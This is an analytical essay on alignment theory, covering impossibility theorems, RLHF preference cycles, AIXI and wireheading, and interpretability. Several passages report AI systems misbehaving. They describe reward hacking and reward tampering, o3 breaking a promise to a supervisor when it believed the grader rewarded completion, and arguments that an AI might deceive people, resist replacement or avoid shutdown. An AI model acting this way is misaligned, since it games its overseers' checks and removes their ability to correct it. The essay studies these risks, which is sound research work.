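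RESI cites cryptography's inventions as having withstood decades of attack, but that record now needs a qualification. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and, according to the companies, pose no immediate threat to the public.

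Goldwasser welcomes attacks of this kind. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence should rest on a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt, not on the absence of attacks. So even in cryptography, the field that RESI takes as its model, trust depends on testing as well as proof. A reduction concentrates the testing on a few simple problems that thousands of experts can attack for decades. The assumptions behind debate are harder to test this way. LWE stays the same from year to year, but whether people can judge a debate correctly depends on how persuasive the debaters are, and each new model may be more persuasive than the last.

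CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that a failed scheme is quick to replace. AI oversight could apply the first recommendation by not relying on debate alone. The second is harder to apply because an AI trained under a failed guarantee might resist being replaced, which an encryption scheme can't do.

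## Do impossibility theorems bind the systems people build?

Cryptographers prove that no efficient attacker can break a scheme. Other researchers have proved equally sweeping results against alignment: no method for checking, agreeing on or reproducing what people want works in every case. These theorems depend heavily on the requirement that a method work in every case. A developer only needs a method that works for one system, or for a family of systems that the developer chooses.

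### Rice's theorem

A property of a program is behavioural if it depends only on what the program does, not on how it is written. Never printing the word LAUNCH is a behavioural property, but having fewer than 100 lines isn't. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

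To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print LAUNCH. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints LAUNCH. The new program prints LAUNCH if and only if P stops, so the checker could also tell whether P ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, but for each program there is still some algorithm that gives the right answer about it. That algorithm can be trivial, because either "always answer safe" or "always answer unsafe" is right about any one program. More usefully, many particular programs have short safety proofs. A programmer can also make any program safe, without understanding it, by adding a filter that deletes LAUNCH from its output.

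Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) draw a similar lesson in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but people can build provably aligned systems out of operations they have already proved to be aligned. Melo and colleagues therefore want alignment built into a system's architecture instead of imposed afterwards. Such operations are hard to find because, while deleting one word is easy to specify, nobody has a comparable specification for "does what people intend".

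Rice's theorem implies that no verifier can give the right verdict on every Turing-complete AI, meaning AI that could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A verifier could still certify some safe systems and answer "don't know" about the rest. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to these systems but draws a stronger conclusion than the theorem supports: "No effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full input domain."

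A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its inputs and answers isn't Turing-complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, not undecidability. An agent that can keep unlimited notes and run its own programs comes closer to the theorem's assumptions, but its developers still need a proof only about that agent.

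### The cost of reaching agreement

Rice's theorem concerns checking a system against a known standard. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) examines how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to agree on the standard. In the set-up, a human, Alice, and a robot, Rob, face a task in which the world can be in any of D states, and an objective gives each state a score between 0 and 1. Alice and Rob have different information and may start with different beliefs about which states are likely. They take turns sending messages, such as their current estimate of the score, and each message lets the other rule out some states. They agree once, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates differ by at most ε.

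The general version has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M tasks with one objective each. Every pair of agents must agree on every objective. In the later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) proves that there exist objectives and starting beliefs for which any method of communication needs at least

Ω(M N² log(1/ε)) bits.

The Ω means "at least this much, up to a constant factor". Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Greater precision raises the bound only slowly, because ε appears inside a logarithm. More computing power doesn't lower the bound, since it counts communication.

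With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 66 million bits if the constant is 1. That is roughly 8 megabytes, a small amount of data for an AI company. The bound becomes prohibitive when M is extremely large, for example if people need a separate objective for every combination of 50 yes-or-no circumstances, about 10¹⁵ in all. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. But the theorem is about the hardest cases, and values may overlap a great deal. For example, someone who learns that a friend objects to lying about money can guess what the friend thinks of lying about health.

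Different starting beliefs can require much more communication. For a broad class of protocols, in which each bit changes the evidence by at most a constant factor and the agents first work out a shared set of starting beliefs, the lower bound rises to Ω(M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)]), where ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs were at the start. D can be extremely large, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of details that matter. By contrast, Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents who already share their starting beliefs can agree after a number of messages that depends on ε and δ but not on D.

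Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power. For two such agents with shared starting beliefs, one task and a very loose standard of agreement, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of steps has more than ten trillion digits. The bound is for one protocol, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long. A separate lower bound is more informative. Agents that learn about each other by random sampling may need about 1/ν samples to detect a small difference ν in their beliefs, so a disagreement about a one-in-a-million event can take a million samples to find. Nayebi infers that in a large enough world, some rare states will always go unchecked, and an AI will be able to score well there without doing what people wanted.

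Nayebi's advice follows from the terms of the formulas. Alignment is tractable when people settle on a short list of objectives, when the task has structure that keeps D small, and when they focus their checks on the situations where failure would be most serious. Nayebi's five-part scheme for corrigible agents is one such list.

The requirement that everyone agrees may be too strong. N includes people as well as machines, so the people must agree with each other too. Existing training methods combine judgements from people who disagree, without trying to make them agree.

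### When majorities go in circles

The usual method of combining judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model that gives each response a single score. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. No score r can reproduce these majorities, because it would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which would make r(A) greater than itself. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

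The standard reward model is also trained to match the size of each majority. The difference between two scores is meant to equal the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first response. Here the odds are 2 to 1 each time, so each of the three differences should be log 2. But differences around a cycle always add up to zero, so they can't all be log 2. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% split where the true split is 67 to 33.

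Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that if there are no ties, some score reproduces all the majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. For three responses, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. For *n* responses and at least three people, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 exponentially as *n* grows.

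This result assumes that people draw their rankings independently at random. The rankings may favour some responses over others, but only within fixed limits, so no response is overwhelmingly better than the rest. A long list therefore contains many responses of similar quality, and a single cycle anywhere among them is enough for the result to hold. Many such cycles would be harmless. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, with between 51% and 53% of the vote. No score can match the majority's preferences among the first three, but a score can still put the fourth on top.

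Such an overall winner is also unlikely under the same assumptions. With three people and *n* responses, its probability falls roughly as 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as many responses make it about ten times less likely. Whether real preferences are this random is an empirical question. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. However, the "voters" were measures such as accuracy and running time, and a single cycle was enough for a subject to count.

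RLHF can go against the majority even when there is no cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Most people prefer blue to each of the others. But standard RLHF in effect ranks options by Borda count, the number of individual comparisons each one wins. Red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so the trained model would favour red. The paper calls this counterintuitive, though there is a case for red, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five people rank blue last.

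RLHF may also do better than these examples suggest. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, set out to explain why it works well in practice despite violating so many principles of voting theory. They showed that it respects consistent majorities if only one person labels each comparison. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* judges RLHF by average usefulness instead of majority votes. It finds that RLHF can come close to the best possible average if the training comparisons come from the same distribution as the original model's outputs. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is fairly moderate unless they are very far apart. So whether diverse preferences defeat RLHF depends partly on the standard used to judge it.

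### Replacing the score with a game

Preference cycles are an obstacle only to methods that require a score for each response. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) instead use a model that estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two language models compete to give the preferred response.

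In the cycle above, a policy that always answers A loses to one that always answers C two times in three. A policy that picks A, B or C with equal probability can't lose on average. Against C, for example, it wins 2/3 of the time when it picks B, 1/3 when it picks A, and 1/2 when it picks C, which averages to 1/2.

The equilibrium is also less sensitive to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues consider three types of people whose preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8% of the population, maximising a reward score produces the same response every time, and a slight shift in the percentages would switch it to another. The equilibrium gives the three responses with probabilities 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%, which change only gradually as the population shifts. Liu and colleagues later proved that if there are no ties, the equilibrium always gives one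 response exactly when that response beats every other by majority vote, and otherwise mixes several.

None of this removes the cycle. Whichever response the policy gives, two thirds of the people would have preferred some other one. Nash learning replaces the single ranking with a lottery, which seems fair for matters of taste but less attractive for a question about medication. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says approaches like this make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but does not regard all of them as settled practice.

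Another response to the impossibility theorems starts from the input that a reward model scores, which is a numerical summary of each answer. Two answers with the same summary get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, proved that the model's avoidable error has exactly two parts. One comes from summaries that leave out differences people care about, and a richer summary reduces it. The other comes from preferences that no score can fit, and a richer summary can increase it by revealing more preference cycles. In experiments with ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, a summary of intermediate size often had the lowest total error. Accounting for these summaries turned the impossibility into a trade-off that developers can measure.

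### Claims that safe AI is impossible

Some papers go much further and claim that mathematics rules out alignment in general. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) begins with a supposed paradox. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules a system should follow, but teaching a rule by example requires examples that cover it completely, and nobody could produce those without the list. In fact, the examples don't have to cover the rule completely. The network described earlier learned to add from 992 sums without seeing the rest. Such generalisation can fail, which is a serious safety worry, but relying on it isn't contradictory.

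Yao then claims that safe networks have measure zero among all networks, just as a line takes up no volume in a room. The proof assumes that some tiny change to the weights will always make a safe network unsafe. This is true only of networks on the edge of being unsafe. For example, a network with one weight *w* might multiply an input between 0 and 1 by *w*, with any output above 1 counted as unsafe. Every weight from 0 to 1 gives a safe network, and at *w* = 0.5 a tiny change leaves the network safe. Tiny changes also leave larger networks safe if they have some margin of safety and that margin varies continuously with the weights.

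Yao's simulation doesn't support the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen policies, 186 (0.372%) had less than a 1% chance of causing harm. This standard is looser than the theorem's, but it was met by a small number of policies. We can also infer little from the simulation about training, which does not pick weights at random.

The claim about verification is stronger. Yao builds a policy from a logical formula so that the policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every combination of true and false values of its variables. Computer scientists know no efficient way to check this for all formulas and doubt that one exists. So a checker that had to handle every policy would probably be too slow to be practical on some of them.

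Yao defends this focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable AI would seek out situations where its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to want a system to be safe on every input. But the theorem is about the worst policy, not the worst input, and developers can try to build systems that are easier to check. It is still an open question whether they can do so without losing much capability, and no theorem of this kind resolves it.

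Yao also argues that learning to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster takes at least a million real-world examples. This is roughly right if the AI learns only from events as they naturally occur. But developers can simulate disasters or include more of them in training, much as Nayebi recommends concentrating on the dangerous cases.

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) uses an odd definition of catastrophe. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The slope of a unit's output changes abruptly at zero, and Yao counts any input near such a boundary as a catastrophic failure, even though the output itself doesn't jump. Moving a ReLU's input from −0.01 to 0.01 raises its output by only 0.01. Under this definition, over 40% of the inputs to a small example network are catastrophically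 unstable. In another example, the largest safe network has a complexity of about 0.00003, where complexity means the number of units or weights, so even a network with one unit would be unsafe, regardless of its use.

The paper's other main argument is that neural networks can approximate any continuous function, that almost all functions are full of catastrophes, and that useful networks must therefore be full of them too. In the first step, the paper confuses what a family of networks can represent with what a trained member of it does. For the second, it cites a theorem by Hassler Whitney that doesn't support the claim. Whitney found that typical smooth maps of the plane have folds only along curves and cusps only at isolated points, so most of the plane has neither.

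Yao concedes that ordinary inputs rarely trigger a catastrophe, while hostile ones can easily do so. Such adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly in a way that makes a network badly wrong, are a real weakness of trained networks. Researchers found them by experiment, and they are better evidence of danger than either proof.

### What impossibility theorems are good for

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) sorted these theorems by mechanism, such as trade-offs or intractability. It found that some were too specific to apply widely and others had implicit assumptions that limited their use. Finding such an assumption can be the most valuable part of studying a theorem, because any method that does what the theorem rules out must violate at least one of its assumptions.

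A sound theorem can also prevent a lot of wasted work. Nobody needs to look for a universal safety checker, and a company can't collect more data to find a score that fits its users' preferences if those preferences form a cycle.

Sometimes an impossibility theorem leads directly to a better design. In 2024 Ge and colleagues proved that even the best-fitting linear reward model can rank one response above another that every voter prefers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) starts from this result and treats principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters. According to Dong and colleagues, it shows that weighting the comparisons suitably in training prevents the failure.

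Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, proposes making this a general method. Each impossibility result should come with a boundary that engineers can compute, an account of what is lost by crossing it, and a rule for staying on the right side. For example, if a system retrieves documents and then writes an answer from them, no single score can show which stage failed. The rule in this case is to use at least as many independent measures as there are stages.

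Most of the theorems about alignment are unfinished by this standard. Liu and colleagues don't give values for the constants in their bound on cycles, and Nayebi's lower bound, stated in Ω notation, also leaves out a constant. Both results show how a problem grows, but a developer can't use them to work out whether the problem is already serious in a particular system.

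## When does a theorem about an idealised agent apply to a real one?

Many theorems describe agents that nobody could build. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 as a model of a learner with unlimited computation. Researchers have used it to predict that a very capable AI working for rewards will take control of whatever provides them. Developers have since trained many models with rewards, so we can compare the prediction with what those models do.

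### AIXI and the reward button

AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It doesn't know what produces these, so it considers every computer program that might. Each program *q* has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that contradict what it has seen so far and follows the plan π that maximises

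Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) · R(*q*, π).

The sum runs over the remaining programs, and R(*q*, π) is the total reward from following the plan if *q* produced the observations and rewards. No computer can do this calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and no algorithm can determine in general which of them will ever produce an output.

Suppose AIXI's programmers press a button to reward it for good work. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that AIXI would try to take control of the button, because this would collect more reward than working out what the programmers want. Researchers call this wireheading. *AIXIjs* (2017) illustrates it with a small grid world in which one tile lets the agent replace all its rewards with the largest number available, about 10¹⁶. The demonstration shows what maximising reward means, but it isn't independent evidence, since the programmer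 put the tile there.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain why more experience of ordinary rewards would not solve the problem. Suppose people type in a reward when they are satisfied. Everything the agent has seen fits equally well with the hypothesis that satisfying people produces reward and the hypothesis that reward is whatever number someone types. The agent can tell the two apart only by taking over the keyboard.

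The experiment can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the keyboard hypothesis is very unlikely. Suppose the agent will run for 1,000 days and earns a reward of 0.8 a day by working honestly. If the hypothesis is right, seizing the keyboard earns 1 a day, a total gain of 200. If it is wrong, the agent loses 0.8 by trying this for one day, provided people let it go back to work. The trial is worthwhile if the agent gives the hypothesis a probability above about 0.4%.

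*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies this reasoning to trained systems. A simple system may associate reward with doing what people want, but a smarter one could realise that tampering with its reward would earn more. The possibility of tampering later would give it a reason to avoid shutdown and deceive people in the meantime.

### What trained models do about reward

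Whether the argument carries over depends on whether a trained model pursues reward. AIXI maximises reward by definition, but Turner objects that a trained network need not. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would have to prefer the reward with no pizza to the pizza with no reward.

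In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen answered with the example of an agent that is repeatedly dropped into new video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, the agent has to test ideas about what raises the score, so it must be able to pursue reward deliberately. Cohen expects it to discover that this strategy works elsewhere too. I find the first step convincing, but the second less so, because people can spend an evening trying to score points without wanting to hack the scoreboard.

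Cohen has also said that the original paper should have been clearer about its first assumption, that the agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does. This was meant to include deliberately modelling where reward comes from, which is what Turner's side disputes.

Trained models do exploit their scoring systems. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the whole scoring function. On one task in the second set, it did so in every run.

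Much of this behaviour differs from what AIXI would do. A model that writes code to pass the tests without solving the problem is exploiting a badly specified task. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reserves "wireheading" for interference with the measurement itself. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models on easier kinds of gaming and then gave them the chance to edit their own reward code. The models did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner cites this result in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. A commenter there doubted that the line between gaming a task and pursuing reward is a natural one. But Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training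 can reinforce thoughts about it.

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues published the best evidence on motives, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained each of two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, to change what it believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used training documents because a model that reads such a claim in its instructions may recognise that it is being tested.

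Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. The researchers used versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On coding tasks, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little.

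This is a serious problem for the view that reward never becomes anything like a goal. These models behaved differently depending on what they thought would earn reward, and more training strengthened the effect. But they did what they thought the grader would reward, and the experiment did not test whether they would take control of the grader. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

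The pattern also varies between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reward hacking was unexpectedly hard to produce with reinforcement learning, probably because Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise it from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalise it much more readily. The theory of AIXI correctly identified a pressure towards the reward signal, but it cannot explain this difference.

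### Modelling or implementation

Cole Wyeth's *Modeling versus Implementation* distinguishes two uses of a theory of agents. One is to model the agents that other people will build and draw conclusions about their safety. The other is to specify a design precisely enough that somebody can eventually code it. Wyeth, who studies AIXI, mostly wants models, and is willing to use AIXI where it seems reliable without believing that it is the one true theory of agency. Wyeth thinks Kosoy and Demski hope to implement their theories.

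In a comment on the post, Kosoy described a spectrum with four levels.

1. Researchers prove theorems about the exact algorithm in the AI, and perhaps verify the code itself.
2. They prove or conjecture theorems about an algorithm that would be feasible in principle. The real code is conceptually very close to it, with good arguments that the differences do not affect safety.
3. The ideal algorithm inspired the real one, but heuristics do much of the work. Kosoy's example is DQN, a method that learned to play video games. It descends from Q-learning, which in its simplest form keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. DQN replaces the table with a neural network.
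4. The ideal model is like AIXI. It is infeasible and bears little direct resemblance to the real system, but there is some reason to expect them to share certain properties.

Kosoy then split the spectrum into three separate questions. How strong is the argument that the object in the theorem resembles the actual code? How strong is the evidence for the formal statement, which may be proved or may be only a conjecture that has survived attempts to refute it? And how well justified are the assumptions?

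Cohen and colleagues' argument belongs at level 4. Its reasoning about the ideal agent is careful, but that agent only weakly resembles trained models, and critics reject the assumption that such models deliberately pursue reward.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* is closer to level 3. It concerns reward models, which developers train and then optimise against in practice. It proves that a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees a good result, but that for any fixed error the result can still be bad. Suppose a reward model is right about 999 of 1,000 equally common responses and wrongly gives the top score to the remaining one, which is harmful. Its average error is tiny, but a system that maximises the score will give the harmful response every time. Real training only approximates this maximisation, but the paper's assumptions are much easier to accept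 than those about AIXI.

A result can rank high on the scale without being important. The proof mentioned earlier, that small changes to one image cannot alter the label a particular network gives it, is at level 1, but it has no bearing on whether an AI shares anyone's aims.

Kosoy wants safety arguments to be as close to level 1 as possible, while Wyeth thinks levels 3 and 4 are the best anyone will realistically manage. Kosoy suggested some ways to do better than that with components nobody fully understands. A neural network might propose answers, each with a formal certificate that a simpler program can check. Or researchers might prove that the system does no worse than one that does nothing, whatever the network proposes. These are research ideas, and the second would be useful only for tasks where doing nothing is safe.

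### Are failures easier to predict than successes?

Wyeth is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict why an alignment plan won't work, but sees a much higher bar for concluding that one will work. A superintelligent agent would search very hard for ways to get what it wants and could find any gap between the model and reality, so a plan that is almost right may fail completely.

The asymmetry is sound for sweeping claims. A single counterexample, even an agent that nobody can build, refutes the claim that rewarding good behaviour will align any agent, however capable. But developers can make the narrower claim that a plan will work for the model they are training. AIXI is evidence against this only if the model shares the property that makes the plan fail for AIXI. Predictions of failure can also be too broad. Löb's theorem, for example, is an obstacle only for agents that demand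 proof.

Ideal models have also produced reassuring results. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) designed an agent that treats reward as evidence about what it should value, not as the thing to maximise. A constraint on its actions, stated in terms of its own beliefs, removes the incentive to wirehead. *Embedded Agency* reports that the problem also vanishes for agents that judge what they observe with a utility function, but warns that it could return if the agent's object recognition is only good on average, because the agent might find something that its recogniser wrongly rates as ideal.

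*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes a different solution, in which the agent judges each plan by its worst outcome among the hypotheses it takes seriously. In the keyboard example, working honestly earns 800 under either hypothesis. A one-day trial of wireheading followed by honest work earns only 799.2 if reward comes from satisfying people, so the pessimistic agent never tries it. This depends on the agent still taking that hypothesis seriously. If it considers only the keyboard hypothesis, seizing the keyboard is worth 1,000, and pessimism does not prevent it.

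Predictions of success and failure thus both depend on assumptions that a real system may violate. The better argument for Wyeth's asymmetry is that wrongly rejecting a safe plan wastes time, whereas wrongly trusting an unsafe one could be catastrophic. But if an ideal model rules out every plan that anyone can carry out, people still have to choose one, and the model no longer helps them choose.

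### Dewey's objection

In 2017 Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had given MIRI a grant. Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* examined MIRI's attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying and that it would be dangerous to build advanced AI without understanding it. But Dewey questioned the work's usefulness, having found no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, or to design a system that avoided the problem.

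Dewey's main example was AIXI, because it is very close to what MIRI wanted and doesn't seem to have been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but Dewey considered this a much weaker argument than MIRI's. Researchers may be able to describe a neural network as an approximation of an ideal predictor, but the description could still be useless for understanding how the network works or fails.

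Nate Soares replied for MIRI that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as preferring simple explanations and searching through trees of possible moves. Soares gave the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of useful basic theory. Machine learning researchers often justify their methods by Bayes's rule for updating probabilities, and Soares hoped that a good theory of uncertainty about logic would be useful in the same way. Soares also compared early mistakes in AI design to the 1970s decision to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision seemed minor but was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

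The reply is a good defence of basic theory, but it doesn't meet Dewey's test. Bayes's rule and Shannon's information theory are tools for parts of a problem, and nobody offers either as a complete description of an AI system. These examples suggest that theorists should aim for useful parts, whether or not the parts fit together.

Nothing since 2017 clearly meets the test as Dewey stated it, but some work comes closer. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses which designs give an agent an incentive to change its own reward function. In one example, an agent that is supposed to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds finds that it can earn more reward by rewriting the function and avoiding correction. That is a prediction about a hypothetical system. Laidlaw's *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* uses a formal definition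 of reward hacking to develop a method that balances the imperfect reward against limits on behaviour, and found that it outperformed existing methods. Here theory helped to fix a real problem, which is most of what Dewey asked for. But the theory defines one kind of failure and is far from a complete account of an agent.

### Four ways the theory could help

The disagreement is partly about what the theory is for. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) identified four arguments that people had been mixing together.

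The most modest claim is *incidental utility*, which holds that we can learn something relevant to safety from research on ideal agents, such as how a flawed decision procedure could go wrong. This is easy to defend, but it gives no reason to prefer the research to other work.

*Deconfusion* is the hope that people will think more clearly about goals and reasoning, even without a finished theory. Its supporters compare working without it to planning a flight to the Moon before anyone has invented calculus. Critics reply that experiments on machine learning systems can also reduce confusion, and that an imprecise theory is a poor basis for work several steps removed from it.

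*Precise specification* aims for a theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up. *Prediction* aims for a theory that describes roughly what an arbitrary agent will do, even if nobody understands its internal workings. In Rice and Manheim's logical terms, the first theory has to work for some system and the second for every system. Critics of both aims doubt that good reasoning is regular enough for a precise theory to describe, or that such a theory would help in practice.

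Specification is logically much easier, but it has become harder to use. Someone has to build the system that the theory describes, and that system has to compete with neural networks that companies have spent years improving. A predictive theory would apply to those networks directly. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, though another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, was explicitly pursuing it. He compared this aim to statistical mechanics, which makes useful predictions about large numbers of particles when calculating from the underlying physics would be impractical.

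A commenter who had helped write that paper told Wyeth that MIRI had not intended to build agents from Bayesian decision theory. The commenter said that reliable designs were an eventual goal, and that the immediate aim was to find out what researchers did not understand. If so, Dewey's test partly assessed the wrong thing. But deconfusion is much harder to test, since people can feel less confused without being any closer to a safe system.

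### Is the study of agents like computer science?

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, argues in *Agent foundations* that the field can reasonably do almost no experiments. Altair thinks agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, just as computation is the same whether a machine uses gears or transistors. Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation in 1936 by thinking about machines, and researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer. Altair believes researchers already have enough information about agents from a lifetime of living among them, but do not yet understand it. Experiments on existing models would not help, in Altair's view, because those models do not yet display the phenomenon in question.

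A critic commenting on the essay disputes nearly all of this. The critic argues that humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, that language models are easy to test, and that a theory that applies to neither would be hard to trust about the first dangerous AI. The critic also suspects that computation is an unusually favourable example, because most intuitively clear ideas have never had such a neat formal definition. Another reader points to Einstein's thought experiments and Shannon's information theory as successes of reasoning from first principles. The critic replies that ideas like these became reliable only after scientists had compared them with observations and discarded the ones that failed.

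Altair is right that some important questions need no new data, and the proofs about logical induction are a good example. But Turing's definition of computation had support that definitions of agency still lack. Alonzo Church proposed a very different definition at about the same time, and the two turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Levins looked for this kind of agreement between independent models in biology. Altair acknowledges that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

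Even an agreed definition of an agent would not settle how closely a particular AI system fits it, which is the critic's most practical question. People fit the description well in some respects and badly in others, and the same may be true of language models. Højmark and colleagues answered a small part of this question for o3 by measuring how much its choices depended on its beliefs about reward, which they could not have calculated from the definition of AIXI.

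## What has the study of particular models found, and how long do the findings last?

Højmark and colleagues could measure how beliefs about reward affected o3 because they had copies of o3 to retrain. Experiments of this kind have produced findings that no theorem about agents had predicted. But the model being studied may soon be obsolete. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model as the company's most capable. By 10 November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2.

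A finding about one model can go out of date because the next model really behaves differently, because the method that produced the finding stops working, or because the next model behaves differently during tests. The remedy depends on the cause, which a change in a test score alone does not show.

### Following one model's computations

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations its parts perform. The obvious parts to study are the neurons, which each combine many inputs into one number. Most neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. To avoid this problem, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute for the layers of neurons. It has many more parts, called features, and only a few are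 active at once. Many features correspond to something a person would recognise, such as Texas or a particular rhyme.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The substitute had 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the model's next word, then removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

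When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", which it could have memorised from a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut that skipped Texas operated alongside this two-step route.

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by experimenting on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model produce other state capitals, and replacing the Texas features with California ones, found using a prompt about Oakland, made it produce "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the effect they had predicted.

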